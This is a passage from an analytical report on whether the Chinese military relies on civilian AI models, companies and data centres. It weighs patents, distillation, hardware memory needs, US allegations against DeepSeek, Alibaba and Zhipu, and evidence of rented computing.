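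These ideas are plausible, because language models could already translate and summarise well in 2024 and an analyst can check a summary against the original. But naming a model in a patent application doesn't prove that the applicant used it. The application for intelligence summaries mentions more than ten models, including Google DeepMind's Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow. DeepMind never released those three publicly, so the Chinese engineers were presumably listing examples.

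In Haver's study, the best evidence that a product reached the military comes from TRS, a Chinese data company. TRS said in its annual report for 2024 that customers for its open-source intelligence model, based on a DeepSeek model, included "multiple defense departments" and two PLA universities. A named customer in an annual report is stronger evidence than a patent, but the company's whole open-source intelligence business earned only about $3.4 million that year, and the universities may be studying the product more than relying on it.

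TRS could also tie the PLA to civilian facilities in a way that a downloaded model doesn't. The company says it has collected more than 500 billion pieces of data from 196 countries and regions. If its PLA customers get new data from TRS's own servers, losing those servers would cut them off from it, even if the model still worked. Haver doesn't say where TRS keeps the data or runs the model.

Haver also searched military procurement records and found hundreds of likely references to generative AI. Only three were likely cases of the PLA or the arms industry buying or trying to buy it for intelligence work. One was a system for spotting outbreaks of infectious disease from online data. Another fifteen cases were plausible, but the documents were too vague to confirm them. Haver concludes that parts of the PLA are probably starting to work with the technology and that outsiders can't tell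 how far they will go.

Some PLA researchers favour slow adoption. In February 2024, a group at the Academy of Military Science warned that if the PLA built ChatGPT-like systems into command and control, the systems' weaknesses could have catastrophic consequences. Others at the academy pointed out how hard it is to train a model on state secrets. Haver adds that models trained to follow Party ideology could make intelligence analysis less objective. If so, a model that repeated official assumptions about American intentions could mislead analysts about why a Chinese data centre had failed.

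### Training on answers from American models

Chinese engineers also use American models to train their own, a technique called distillation. They collect a strong "teacher" model's answers to a set of questions and train a "student" model on them. Distillation appeals to teams short of computing power because they can reuse one expensive answer many times, a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In a civilian example from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.

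Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported on a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents. Sunny Cheung had analysed more than 60 of the papers for the Jamestown Foundation, and Reuters found about two dozen more cases.

One example comes from PLA Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, according to the version of the article on MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site. Its researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize software code and used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. Reuters describes the code as sensitive, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' caution. Perhaps they sent OpenAI only unclassified code.

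Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a model that monitors social media. Anthropic says it doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China.

Distillation is also an ordinary way to shrink a model that an organisation already has, so the review doesn't show that the Chinese military copied American AI in all of its more than 80 cases. The National University of Defense Technology used distillation in 2024 to fit an image-processing model onto drones, so that they could analyse video even with their communications cut. Researchers at the Academy of Military Science used it to run target recognition on tactical hardware in a simulated naval operation. The article doesn't state that either project distilled an American model, and it doesn't count the projects that did. GPT-3.5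 and Claude 3 Haiku were also cheap models, well behind the best American ones by 2025.

A distilled model usually learns only some of its teacher's skills, but it no longer needs the teacher after training. OpenAI could shut down GPT-3.5 tomorrow without affecting the model inside Unit 96941's network. Chinese military researchers have begun to worry about others using distillation against them. In January 2026, a team at the Army Engineering University proposed ways to stop outsiders from reconstructing a model's abilities from its public answers.

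### How much hardware a copy needs

Whether the PLA can run these models without a commercial data centre depends largely on memory. To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold the model's weights in fast memory. The memory needed for the weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. DeepSeek's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes (GB) at one byte each. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 GB at two bytes each.

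In May 2025, a PLA laboratory wanted sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. Each chip has 80 GB of memory, for a total of 1,280 GB. Huawei's Ascend 910B, a common Chinese alternative, has 64 GB, and a typical server with eight of them has 512 GB. The table gives the smallest number of chips that could hold each model's weights.

| Model | Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Memory for weights | H100 chips | Ascend 910B chips |
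|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 2 | 64 GB | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 70 billion | 2 | 140 GB | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 1 | 397 GB | 5 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V3 or R1 | 671 billion | 1 | 671 GB | 9 | 11 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 1 | 1,000 GB | 13 | 16 |

Real systems need somewhat more memory, because the chips also have to store the text they are working on. Even so, the laboratory's sixteen H100s could run the full DeepSeek model with 609 GB to spare, and two Ascend servers could run it with 353 GB to spare.

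The laboratory asked for much more memory than it needed just to run its two models, which together take up 204 GB. It may have wanted to run many copies at once, or to train the models further. A common method of training every parameter in a model takes about 16 bytes for each one, because the computer must also store the pending changes and a running record of earlier ones. For a 70-billion-parameter model, that comes to 1,120 GB, which would nearly fill sixteen H100s.

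DeepSeek-70B is almost certainly a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on answers from R1, since the 70-billion-parameter model DeepSeek published in January 2025 has "Llama" in its name. A PLA laboratory was apparently still planning to use an American model a year after the ChatBIT paper, although the model came through a Chinese company.

The biggest Chinese models have grown since then. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 already had a trillion parameters in July 2025, and newer open-weight models, such as Kimi K3 (discussed in Fedasiuk 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*), may be larger. A model with two trillion parameters would need 2,000 GB of memory at one byte per parameter. That is more than the sixteen H100s have, but it would still fit on a few servers, which a headquarters could keep in one room.

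Engineers can also round the weights to fit them into less memory. At half a byte per parameter, DeepSeek would take up about 336 GB and fit on a single Ascend server. Rounding can make a model worse, though. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 situations from real conflicts and scored their decisions from 0 to 1. It also tested the three smallest on a gaming laptop at different levels of rounding. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.19 at two bytes per parameter and 0.15 at half a byte, and the share of its decisions that complied with the laws of war fell from 38.5% to 14.5%.

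The small models were bad at the task even before rounding, and the team didn't round the large ones, so DeepSeek might lose much less from it. But the large models did much better than the small ones. In open terrain, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.85 and Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.36. A PLA unit that wants good advice from a language model probably needs a server, while a drone or a vehicle has to make do with a small model trained for a narrow job.

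The chips could be American or Chinese. Reuters found 35 patent applications from the previous two years that mentioned Nvidia's A100 and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend, all from the National University of Defense Technology and seven other universities with a history of defence research. These counts are weak evidence of what the PLA uses now, because laboratories may have bought the A100s before the United States banned their export in 2022. A model installed on either chip will keep working even if its developer's data centre is destroyed.

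The PLA might have to wait longer for better models, since China's most capable ones come from commercial laboratories, as far as McFaul and Bresnick know. Contractors might also be unable to supply fixes or new data. AI advances so quickly that a model could seem outdated within a year if nothing replaced it, but officers might not notice any difference for months.

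## Government allegations about DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu

The PLA can download an open-weight model and adapt it without help from the company that made it. American officials say some Chinese AI companies have helped anyway. If the officials are right, parts of Chinese military intelligence may rely on the companies' staff and computers, a reliance that the procurement records and technical papers don't show. But the officials have kept most of their evidence secret, and they work for a government that is trying to hold back China's AI industry.

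### What a company can offer beyond a download

"Support" for the military could mean only that officers met a company's employees. It could also mean that the company delivered a finished product, such as a dataset or a customised model, and had no further involvement. If the company instead does ongoing work for the PLA, its facilities could matter a great deal in a war.

If a PLA unit uses a model on a company's servers and the data centre fails, the unit loses access to the model unless the company can move the work to another site. A unit running its own copy does not depend on the company's data centre.

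By renting access, the unit gets the newest model, even if the company hasn't released its weights, and can use far more chips than a headquarters has room for. Renting is also becoming a normal way to buy Chinese AI. Zhipu's revenue grew nearly 400% in the first half of 2026, to 954 million yuan, as the company moved sharply towards cloud services, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Revenue Rises Nearly 400% as Cloud Business Gains Ground* (2026). But the company's computers process every question, so an employee or a foreign hacker might learn what an intelligence unit is looking for.

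Losing other kinds of service would affect the PLA more slowly. If a feed of new data stopped, the data might be out of date in days, and the PLA might not need a company's engineers until something broke. Engineers can also maintain a model on the PLA's own premises, so proof that a company provides a continuing service wouldn't prove that the PLA depends on the company's data centres.

### DeepSeek and the State Department

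In June 2025 a senior State Department official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters in an interview carried by the Taipei Times that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" help to China's armed forces and intelligence services and would probably continue to do so. Capital Brief's *US accuses DeepSeek of aiding China’s military, evading export controls* quotes the official as saying that the effort went "above and beyond open-source access" to DeepSeek's models, meaning that the company had done more than release models that PLA engineers could download.

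As evidence, the official said that DeepSeek appeared in more than 150 procurement records for the PLA and the Chinese defence industry, and that it had provided technology services to PLA research institutes. Nine Republican chairmen in Congress repeated both claims in a letter to the Pentagon that December (Moolenaar, Scott and colleagues, 2025). The procurement records are weak evidence that DeepSeek helped the PLA. A supplier such as 100 Trust can sell the PLA a machine that runs DeepSeek's models, and DeepSeek's name may appear in the record even if nobody at DeepSeek knows about the sale.

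The technology services would be better evidence, because they would show that DeepSeek supplied the institutes, perhaps on a continuing basis. But the letter doesn't name the institutes or describe the services. DeepSeek could have run models for them on its own servers or sent an engineer to a laboratory for an afternoon.

The State Department had an interest in making the charge because DeepSeek's success had made people question whether American limits on chip exports were working. The official also accused the company of using shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade those limits. NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls* also lists the claim that DeepSeek shares user data with Beijing's surveillance apparatus. These two allegations would be reasons to restrict DeepSeek, but they don't show that it works for the PLA.

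Beijing rejected the report within days, but too briefly to settle whether it was true. Senior Colonel Zhang Xiaogang, a defence ministry spokesman, said, "We object to any slander and smear against the Chinese side" (Jiang, 2025, *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use*).

The chairmen's letter takes its account of DeepSeek's military ties from the Reuters interview with an anonymous official, so it adds no independent support, though the official could still be right. The letter also apparently misdates the interview to October 2025 and credits the Jamestown study by Cheung and Lau to a "James Dewey". Several web addresses in its footnotes contain a tag that ChatGPT adds to links, so a chatbot may have helped produce the references.

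### The White House memo on Alibaba

In mid-November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba provides technical support for Chinese military "operations" against American targets. According to an AFP report on TRT World, the memo also claimed that Alibaba gives the Chinese authorities and the PLA customer data, including IP addresses, wifi information and payment records. Barchart's summary of the story, *White House memo alleges Alibaba aided Chinese military cyber operations*, adds allegations that Alibaba provided AI services to the PLA and that its employees passed on knowledge of "zero-day" flaws, which are weaknesses that a program's makers don't yet know about and so haven't fixed.

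If all this is true, Alibaba is helping with intelligence and probably with hacking, which is much closer to the work of a command and intelligence system than drafting paperwork is. But an attack on Alibaba's data centres would affect each kind of help differently. The PLA could keep using the customer records it already had but would get no new ones. Employees could still describe software flaws from anywhere. Losing enough of Alibaba's cloud would stop the AI services if they run there, but they might run on the PLA's own machines.

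The memo contained declassified top-secret intelligence, according to Free Malaysia Today's *White House says Alibaba helping Chinese military target US, FT reports* (2025), but the Financial Times couldn't verify its claims. The memo gave no details of what the PLA was targeting in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Memo Claims Alibaba Has China Military Ties, FT Says* (2025).

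Alibaba told AFP that the article's claims were "completely false" and called the leak a malicious attempt to undermine President Trump's trade deal with China. The timing makes this motive plausible, since the memo was dated 1 November, just after Trump had met Xi in South Korea. But a leaker with that motive could still have used an accurate memo.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, had called in May for American stock exchanges to remove Alibaba. The committee's press release *Moolenaar* (2025), issued three days after the first reports, cites the story in support of his campaign and argues that Alibaba has "no choice" but to give the Party sensitive data and software flaws. Chinese law obliges companies to assist the state in some circumstances, but that isn't evidence that Alibaba has done what the memo alleges. The research firm Trivium China (2025) wondered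 whether Washington was looking for a reason to act against Chinese suppliers of open models, because several big American technology companies had used Qwen.

### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies, which Congress requires it to publish under Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law. Alibaba was one of 65 entities added, while 10 were removed, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). The list now has 188 entities. Since 30 June the Pentagon has been barred from signing or renewing contracts directly with these companies, and a ban on indirect contracts takes effect a year later, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*.

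The Pentagon's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gives two reasons for listing Alibaba. It describes the company as "indirectly affiliated" with the commission that supervises China's state-owned enterprises, and it classes Alibaba as a contributor to military-civil fusion because of an affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The entry doesn't mention the PLA, customer data or operations against American targets. Baidu, the search company, and SenseTime, which makes image-recognition software, are listed for the same two reasons.

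The Pentagon's notice does allege PLA ties for other companies. It describes Tencent, the owner of WeChat, as indirectly affiliated with the PLA, and TP-Link, which makes routers, as directly affiliated. Officials may have doubted the White House memo's claims about Alibaba, or they may have believed them but preferred a reason that was easier to defend in court than secret intelligence. In any case, they had made their decision about Alibaba before the date on the memo. Moolenaar and colleagues cite reports that the deputy secretary of war had told Congress on 7 October 2025 that Alibaba belonged on the list.

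DeepSeek and Zhipu are not on the Pentagon's list. Moolenaar and colleagues had asked for DeepSeek to be added, along with several firms that are now listed, including the robot maker Unitree. DeepSeek's absence doesn't necessarily mean the Pentagon has cleared it, because the list covers only companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States, and DeepSeek may not do so.

Alibaba sued later in June, arguing in its petition that "a regulator is not an affiliate" (Tang, 2026, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*). The company denied any relationship with the state-assets commission and said it held no military licence. It also pointed out that every company operating in China, including American ones, must follow the industry ministry's rules. That is a good argument, unless the Pentagon can show that Alibaba's connection with the ministry goes beyond following those rules.

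The Chinese government objects to the whole list. Its embassy in Washington accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" (Tang, 2026, *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD*).

In 2021 an American court threw out the Pentagon's listing of the phone maker Xiaomi under an earlier law, because the government hadn't adequately shown that the PLA owned, controlled or was affiliated with the company. The drone maker DJI lost a similar case in 2025 and is appealing. Alibaba won a partial victory on 26 October 2026, when a judge in San Jose ordered the government to stop enforcing a ban on Pentagon business with firms that lobby for the company, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026). The order deals with a penalty attached to the listing and doesn't decide whether Alibaba helps the PLA.

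The list could affect how Beijing interprets an attack, even if the published reasons for it are thin. If the American government calls Alibaba a Chinese military company and somebody then wrecks an Alibaba data centre, Chinese leaders could reasonably suspect that the attacker was aiming at the PLA. They could suspect this without believing the label themselves, as long as they thought Washington believed it.

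### Visits to Zhipu's headquarters

The two House committees that investigated Chinese models in 2026 said that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August, according to IANS. The committees believed the bureau's work included signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and Zhipu, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

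American intelligence agencies generally use "moderate confidence" for a judgement that is plausible and credibly sourced but lacks strong corroboration. If the committees meant the same, they were presenting the channel only as a reasonable inference. The public annex on the visits is short, since the House Homeland Security Committee's contents list has the next annex starting on the same page.

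The visits show at most that the bureau was in contact with Zhipu. The bureau had good reason to be interested in the company, because the American government's standards institute had identified one of its models as the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber tasks, according to the same House report. But the bureau could download that model without visiting the company. If the visits were about Zhipu's models, the visitors may have wanted technical help, early access to a new version, or something else they couldn't download. They could also have come to discuss a purchase or to warn the company about foreign hackers.

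Zhipu doesn't seem to have replied publicly to the claim. When the US Commerce Department moved earlier to restrict American exports to it, Zhipu objected that the decision lacked a factual basis (Cash, *Chinese AI-related firm Zhipu says strongly opposes inclusion in US export control*).

Bloomberg has reported an older connection between Zhipu and Chinese intelligence, as summarised by Seyfferth (2026) on the German website Dr. Web. Four of Zhipu's founders worked on a research project partly funded by an institute that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, considers close to China's intelligence services. The founders may have kept contacts from the project, but the funding isn't evidence that Zhipu works for the Cyberspace Force today.

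The committees' chairmen wanted Washington to extend its restrictions from DeepSeek to other Chinese models, and a link between Zhipu and military hackers helped their case. They also drew on a September 2026 advisory from the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency. According to Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, the advisory accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness". China's foreign ministry told Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". Even if the agencies are right, their accusation concerns copying American models, not supplying the PLA.

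### Selling intelligence on American forces

Some Chinese companies apparently sell military intelligence openly. In April 2026 the Washington Post reported that Chinese firms were marketing intelligence from the Iran war that "exposed" American forces. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited the story twelve days later in testimony to the House Select Committee on China. His testimony called for action against Chinese companies that copy American AI.

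Marketing shows that a firm wants customers and claims to have something to sell, but it doesn't show that the PLA is a customer or that officers directed the work. A firm with no military customers might advertise its ability to find American forces just to get attention. A contract, like the one the satellite-data company PIESAT won from the PLA, would be much better evidence.

If the PLA did buy such a product, it could depend more on the seller than it does on DeepSeek or Alibaba for a downloaded model. Ships and aircraft move, so a report on their positions may be useless by the next day. The seller would have to keep collecting images and signals, processing them and sending out the results, and a failure at its data centre could interrupt all of that within hours. The PLA has its own reconnaissance satellites, though, so it might lose only a useful supplement to them.

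## Data-centre surveys: whose computers the PLA could be using

Telecom companies, internet companies and local governments own most of China's big AI data centres. If the PLA regularly runs its software in them, an attack on a civilian centre could stop military work. Researchers can often find out who owns a centre, but learning whose programs run in it is much harder.

### East Data, West Computing

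Most of China's demand for computing comes from its rich eastern cities, where land and electricity are expensive. The west has cool air and plenty of wind, solar and hydroelectric power. Guizhou, a poor inland province, began trying to attract data centres in the early 2010s, and in 2021 four national agencies turned the idea into a national plan, according to China Brief's *Energy and AI Coordination in the 'Eastern Data Western Computing' Plan* (2025). The government launched the programme, usually called "East Data, West Computing", in February 2022.

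The programme has eight hubs. Four serve big urban regions: Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei; the Yangtze delta around Shanghai; Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macao; and Chengdu and Chongqing. The others are in Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia. Within the hubs, planners marked out ten clusters where they want companies to build data centres.

Planners meant the four remote hubs for work that can wait, such as "background processing, offline analysis, and storage backup". The hubs also suit AI training. They would suit much military research and the slower kinds of intelligence analysis, but not a system that warns a ship about an incoming missile.

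At the end of March 2026, China had 1.88 million PFLOPS of AI computing capacity, more than 80% of it in the eight hubs, according to CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international service. (A PFLOPS is 10^15 arithmetic operations per second.) An Nvidia H100 provides about one PFLOPS at the numerical precision used in this count, so the total is comparable to nearly two million H100s. By the end of June, capacity had reached 2.185 million PFLOPS (Yan, 2026). The sixteen H100s that the PLA laboratory wanted in 2025 would provide less than a hundred-thousandth of that.

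Some clusters have grown very fast. Qingyang, a city in Gansu, had no large server halls in 2021. It had more than 110,000 PFLOPS by the end of 2025 and expects to pass 200,000 by the end of 2026, according to People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026). That would be about 9% of the June national total, so a power failure or a few cut cables there could affect many customers at once.

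### Who owns the machines

The three state-owned phone carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, are among the biggest builders of data centres. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that China Mobile is developing gigawatt-scale parks. Private companies also build their own centres. China Brief describes an Alibaba site in Zhangjiakou, north-west of Beijing, and Tencent and Huawei sites in Guizhou. GDS and Chindata run centres for other companies. The American private equity firm Bain Capital has backed Chindata. Three of China's largest banks have planned centres in Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia.

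Knowing who owns a data centre may not help much in identifying who uses its computers. One company can own the building and another the servers inside, while a third rents time on the servers and resells it. If a PLA unit buys time from the reseller, the building's owner might not know, let alone a foreign researcher reading company records.

### How far the national network can move work

Beijing also wants to join the centres into a "national integrated computing power network", so that customers anywhere can use spare machines elsewhere. The central authorities included the network in a list of priorities in the autumn of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026). As People's Daily explains, the network carries data and computing tasks, not computing power, so the comparison officials like to make with the electricity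 grid is a little misleading.

Suppose a company in Shanghai wants to train a model. It tells a scheduling platform what kind of chips it needs, how soon and at what price. The platform finds a centre with suitable machines available, perhaps in Ningxia. The company sends its data and program there over fibre-optic cable, and the centre trains the model and sends it back.

All of this depends on knowing which machines are free, so engineers began with monitoring. Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state laboratory in Shenzhen, runs a test platform that tracks the location, workload and use of AI computers across the country. In June 2026 it covered 1.37 million PFLOPS, or about 72% of the national total as of March. In August the share was still about 70%, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026).

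The industry ministry has its own platform, which had connected to all 31 provincial-level regions on the mainland by September, according to *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (Lin, 2026). It includes an online shop where more than 200 suppliers offer some 2,000 computing products, and over 10,000 companies have registered as users.

But monitoring a machine doesn't give anyone control over it. Lin lists nationwide scheduling among the platform's next steps. In June researchers at Peng Cheng were still developing a control centre for large computing tasks, according to Xinwen Lianbo's *A Rapidly Expanding Computing Network Set to Create Millions of Jobs* (2026). A China Mobile manager told People's Daily it was still unsettled whether the network needed a single scheduling authority and how the participants should share the proceeds. CAICT, the ministry's own research institute, complained in *算力互联网体系架构研究报告*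 (2026) that computing in other regions, or under other owners, was hard to find, move and use well.

Some computing jobs do move between centres. According to Guiyang Daily's *织就算力一张网* (2026), a centre in Zhengzhou takes work from Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen and sends back the results, and one of its managers says that sharing work among centres raised use across the network from under 50% to full capacity. The centre belongs to the "national supercomputing internet", which links more than 30 centres. It supplied ten billion core-hours in 2024 (a core-hour is one processor core working for one hour), and its average customer used about three centres at once, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu. So the network can already move large numbers of research jobs, at least among centres that have agreed to take part.

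Low use was an early reason for building the network. In July 2025 many centres were running at only 20–30% of capacity, and developers had cancelled more than 100 projects in 18 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*, which drew on Reuters reporting. A year later the industry ministry (MIIT) put the utilisation of computing facilities at 71.4%. The two figures may not measure the same thing. Under MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), officials were to track how many racks had equipment in them, but installed equipment can still be idle. Fang Lei, who chairs a cloud-computing company, said in 2026 that most customers apart from model developers rarely use even 20% of their chips' capacity (Wang and Yang, 2026, *九章云极董事长方磊*). Spare capacity would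 leave plenty of room for the military to rent computing power, but it isn't evidence that the military does so.

Distance was another obstacle. Beijing wanted signals to cross the network within 20 milliseconds, and in 2025 many western centres missed the target. By the spring of 2026 the eight hubs had largely met it, according to Huanqiu. A language model takes seconds to write an answer, so an analyst wouldn't notice a 20-millisecond delay. The volume of data can be a bigger problem. Sending 100 terabytes of satellite images over a 10-gigabit-per-second line takes about 22 hours, and Xinwen Lianbo reports that the growth in computing is straining the east–west cables.

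The hardest obstacle is probably the mixture of chips. Programmers use software called CUDA for Nvidia chips and CANN for Huawei's, and a program written for one generally must be adapted to run on the other. A scheduling platform can offer customers a choice of hardware, but it can't simply move a job from an Nvidia centre to a Huawei one.

The network therefore gives the PLA little backup so far. If a centre failed during a military job, another could take over only with compatible chips, a current copy of the data and permission to handle it. A unit that rents computing might therefore depend on one building, even though China has spare machines elsewhere.

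### The Strider–SCSP survey

The most detailed attempt to link data centres to the PLA is *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). Strider sells intelligence on such links to companies and governments. SCSP is an American non-profit that wants the United States to stay ahead in AI.

Strider searched Chinese sources for facilities called "intelligent computing centres" or "supercomputing centres" that were for machine learning or similar work. It included only those that belonged to a Chinese organisation and became public before March 2025. It found 207, of which 106 were at least partly open and 101 had only been announced. The list is incomplete, since an analyst at a Chinese government-linked research centre had counted more than 250 finished or under construction by mid-2024.

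The researchers then identified 318 owners, operators and suppliers of AI technology: 228 companies, 77 government bodies and 13 universities or research institutes. They added the companies' 602 direct parents, 64 of which were presumably already on the list, for a total of 856. Finally, they checked each of the 856 for ties to the PLA, the arms industry or organisations under American restrictions, and found at least one for 88, or about 10%.

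| Tie | Organisations | Share of 856 | Examples of what counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLA | 59 | 6.9% | Registration as a PLA supplier, or a place on the American list of Chinese military companies |
| Arms industry | 53 | 6.2% | Buying from or selling to a state-owned arms group |
| American restrictions | 29 | 3.4% | Owning, belonging to, supplying or buying from a restricted organisation |
| Any of these | 88 | 10.3% | Some organisations had more than one kind of tie |

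A tie to the PLA does not show that a data centre runs military workloads. A company can register as a PLA supplier because it sells air conditioners to barracks, and its data centre may still serve only hospitals and game studios. If the tie belongs to the parent company, the centre may have no contact with the military. A company can also come to count as tied to the PLA because American officials add it to a list. When the Pentagon named Alibaba and Baidu as Chinese military companies in June 2026, both would have started to count as having a PLA tie, if they didn't already, without any change in what their computers were doing.

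Strider and SCSP also use the word "affiliated" rather loosely. They found that 25 of the 318 owners, operators and suppliers had worked on AI research with a "PLA-affiliated" institute since 2017. China Telecom is a solid example, as it published research with the PLA's National University of Defense Technology in 2025. But elsewhere they call Tsinghua and Zhejiang universities PLA-affiliated. Both are civilian, although Tsinghua has won PLA contracts.

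The 7% figure could also be too low for the centres themselves, because it is a share of organisations. One organisation may be involved in dozens of centres, and the three state carriers were all on the Pentagon's list when Strider did its survey. A PLA unit could also rent computing through a reseller from a centre whose owners have no military ties. The survey therefore doesn't show what share of China's AI data centres work for the PLA.

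### Chengdu's advertising and Hainan's undersea servers

The survey's most suggestive case is the Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center, which two state-owned companies and Huawei set up with about $1.5 billion. It opened in 2022 as a general-purpose AI centre, but it also advertises "smart military" services, including drone development, databases for the military, visual analysis of data for combat, and automated maintenance. Strider found neither state-owned company on an American restricted list, so checking only those lists would have missed them.

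The advertising is good evidence that the Chengdu centre's managers want military customers, but it doesn't show that they have any, or that a customer's finished system runs in Chengdu. The centre's software as of 2023 included programs for machine learning, electromagnetics and fluid dynamics, which looks more like what an engineering laboratory would use than a military headquarters. A military database would be more worrying if the PLA kept the live copy at the centre.

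The Hainan Subsea Intelligent Computing Center has much closer documented ties to the military. Its servers sit 30 metres underwater off Lingshui county, where seawater cools them. One of the three companies behind it, Highlander, has been under American sanctions since 2022, and Strider's data link its business network to 18 military entities. Another, Sinnet, is a registered PLA supplier and helped to build the national supercomputing centre in Changsha. The third belongs to the provincial government.

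But those ties may have nothing to do with the servers. Highlander also makes navigation equipment for ships, which would give it other reasons to deal with a navy. Sinnet works with an American cloud provider in China, but that doesn't show that the undersea centre serves the United States. The only use that Strider and SCSP describe, supporting assistants based on DeepSeek's models, sounds civilian. They say the centre can handle about 7,000 conversations per second.

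Lingshui also has the military airfield where a damaged American spy plane made an emergency landing in 2001. The undersea data centre isn't part of the airfield just because it is nearby, but a Chinese general who heard of an explosion off Lingshui would probably think of the airfield before the chatbots running in the centre.

### When military users rent computing

Purchasing records are better evidence than ownership, because they show the PLA asking for time on somebody else's computers. In July 2024, according to McFaul and Bresnick, a PLA unit requested 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. Ten million core-hours would keep 10,000 processor cores busy for about 42 days. That is enough computing for a serious research project, but only a thousandth of what the national supercomputing internet supplied that year.

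The unit asked for a fixed quantity of core-hours, which is how scientists usually buy time for simulations, rather than a permanent service. The mixture of hardware also matters, because the unit wanted particular Nvidia chips and a Huawei centre with thousands of idle chips couldn't have met the request.

At least one military buyer, the PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force, has awarded an agreement for hours on AI chips. It went to the cloud company Paratera and was worth 20 million yuan ($2.8 million), according to WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). WireScreen, a corporate intelligence company, examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government purchasing records from 2019 to 2025. Under this kind of agreement, the chips stay in a commercial data centre and the military sends its jobs there. If an hour on an A100 chip cost ten yuan, the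 agreement would pay for two million hours, or roughly 230 chips running all year.

This is the clearest public case of the PLA paying to use a civilian company's AI computing. However, the buyer is the force that handles supplies, transport and military hospitals, so it could be using the computing for anything from medical research to planning deliveries, and not necessarily for command or intelligence.

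Renting may be getting more common. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) found that military buyers relied increasingly on middlemen and rented computing as American export rules tightened. An OECD incident summary, *Chinese Military-Affiliated Institutions Seek Advanced Nvidia AI Chips Despite Export Controls* (2026), reports that several military-linked universities have also tried to buy or rent advanced Nvidia chips, including the H200. If renting is growing, export controls could be making the PLA more dependent on shared data centres. A unit that can't get a banned chip delivered may still be able to use one already in China, and American officials would have no shipment to stop.

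The national supercomputing centres are an older example of sharing. The one in Tianjin has more than 6,000 clients, including defence agencies, according to Yee's CNN report, *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers*. In February 2026 an account called FlamingChina offered to sell what it said were more than ten petabytes of data from the centre, roughly the capacity of 10,000 good laptops. The seller linked the data to the National University of Defense Technology and the state-owned aircraft maker AVIC, among others.

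CNN couldn't verify where the data came from, but several experts who looked at samples thought they were genuine. The samples included documents marked "secret" and simulations of bombs and missiles. Dakota Cary of the security company SentinelOne said the samples were what he would expect from a supercomputing centre, and that most of the centre's customers had little reason to keep their own supercomputers.

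If the leak is real, defence researchers put secret work on a computer that thousands of outsiders also used. That would weaken the common assumption that Chinese secrecy rules keep all sensitive military work on closed networks. The hacker claimed to have taken the data over about six months without anyone noticing, so the rules may not have protected it well either. But the samples Yee describes are about designing weapons, and a missile designed with the Tianjin computer's help doesn't need the computer to fly.

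### The PLA's own machines and networks

Most of the purchasing evidence, however, suggests that the PLA owns its computers. In the largest contract in WireScreen's study, the National University of Defense Technology bought a cluster of 474 servers for 396 million yuan (about $55 million), nearly twenty times the value of the Paratera agreement. In January 2024 a Cyberspace Force unit sought servers with A100-class chips to run hashcat, a program for cracking passwords. In July 2025 another buyer sought a server with Nvidia H20 chips for simulation, according to McFaul and Bresnick.

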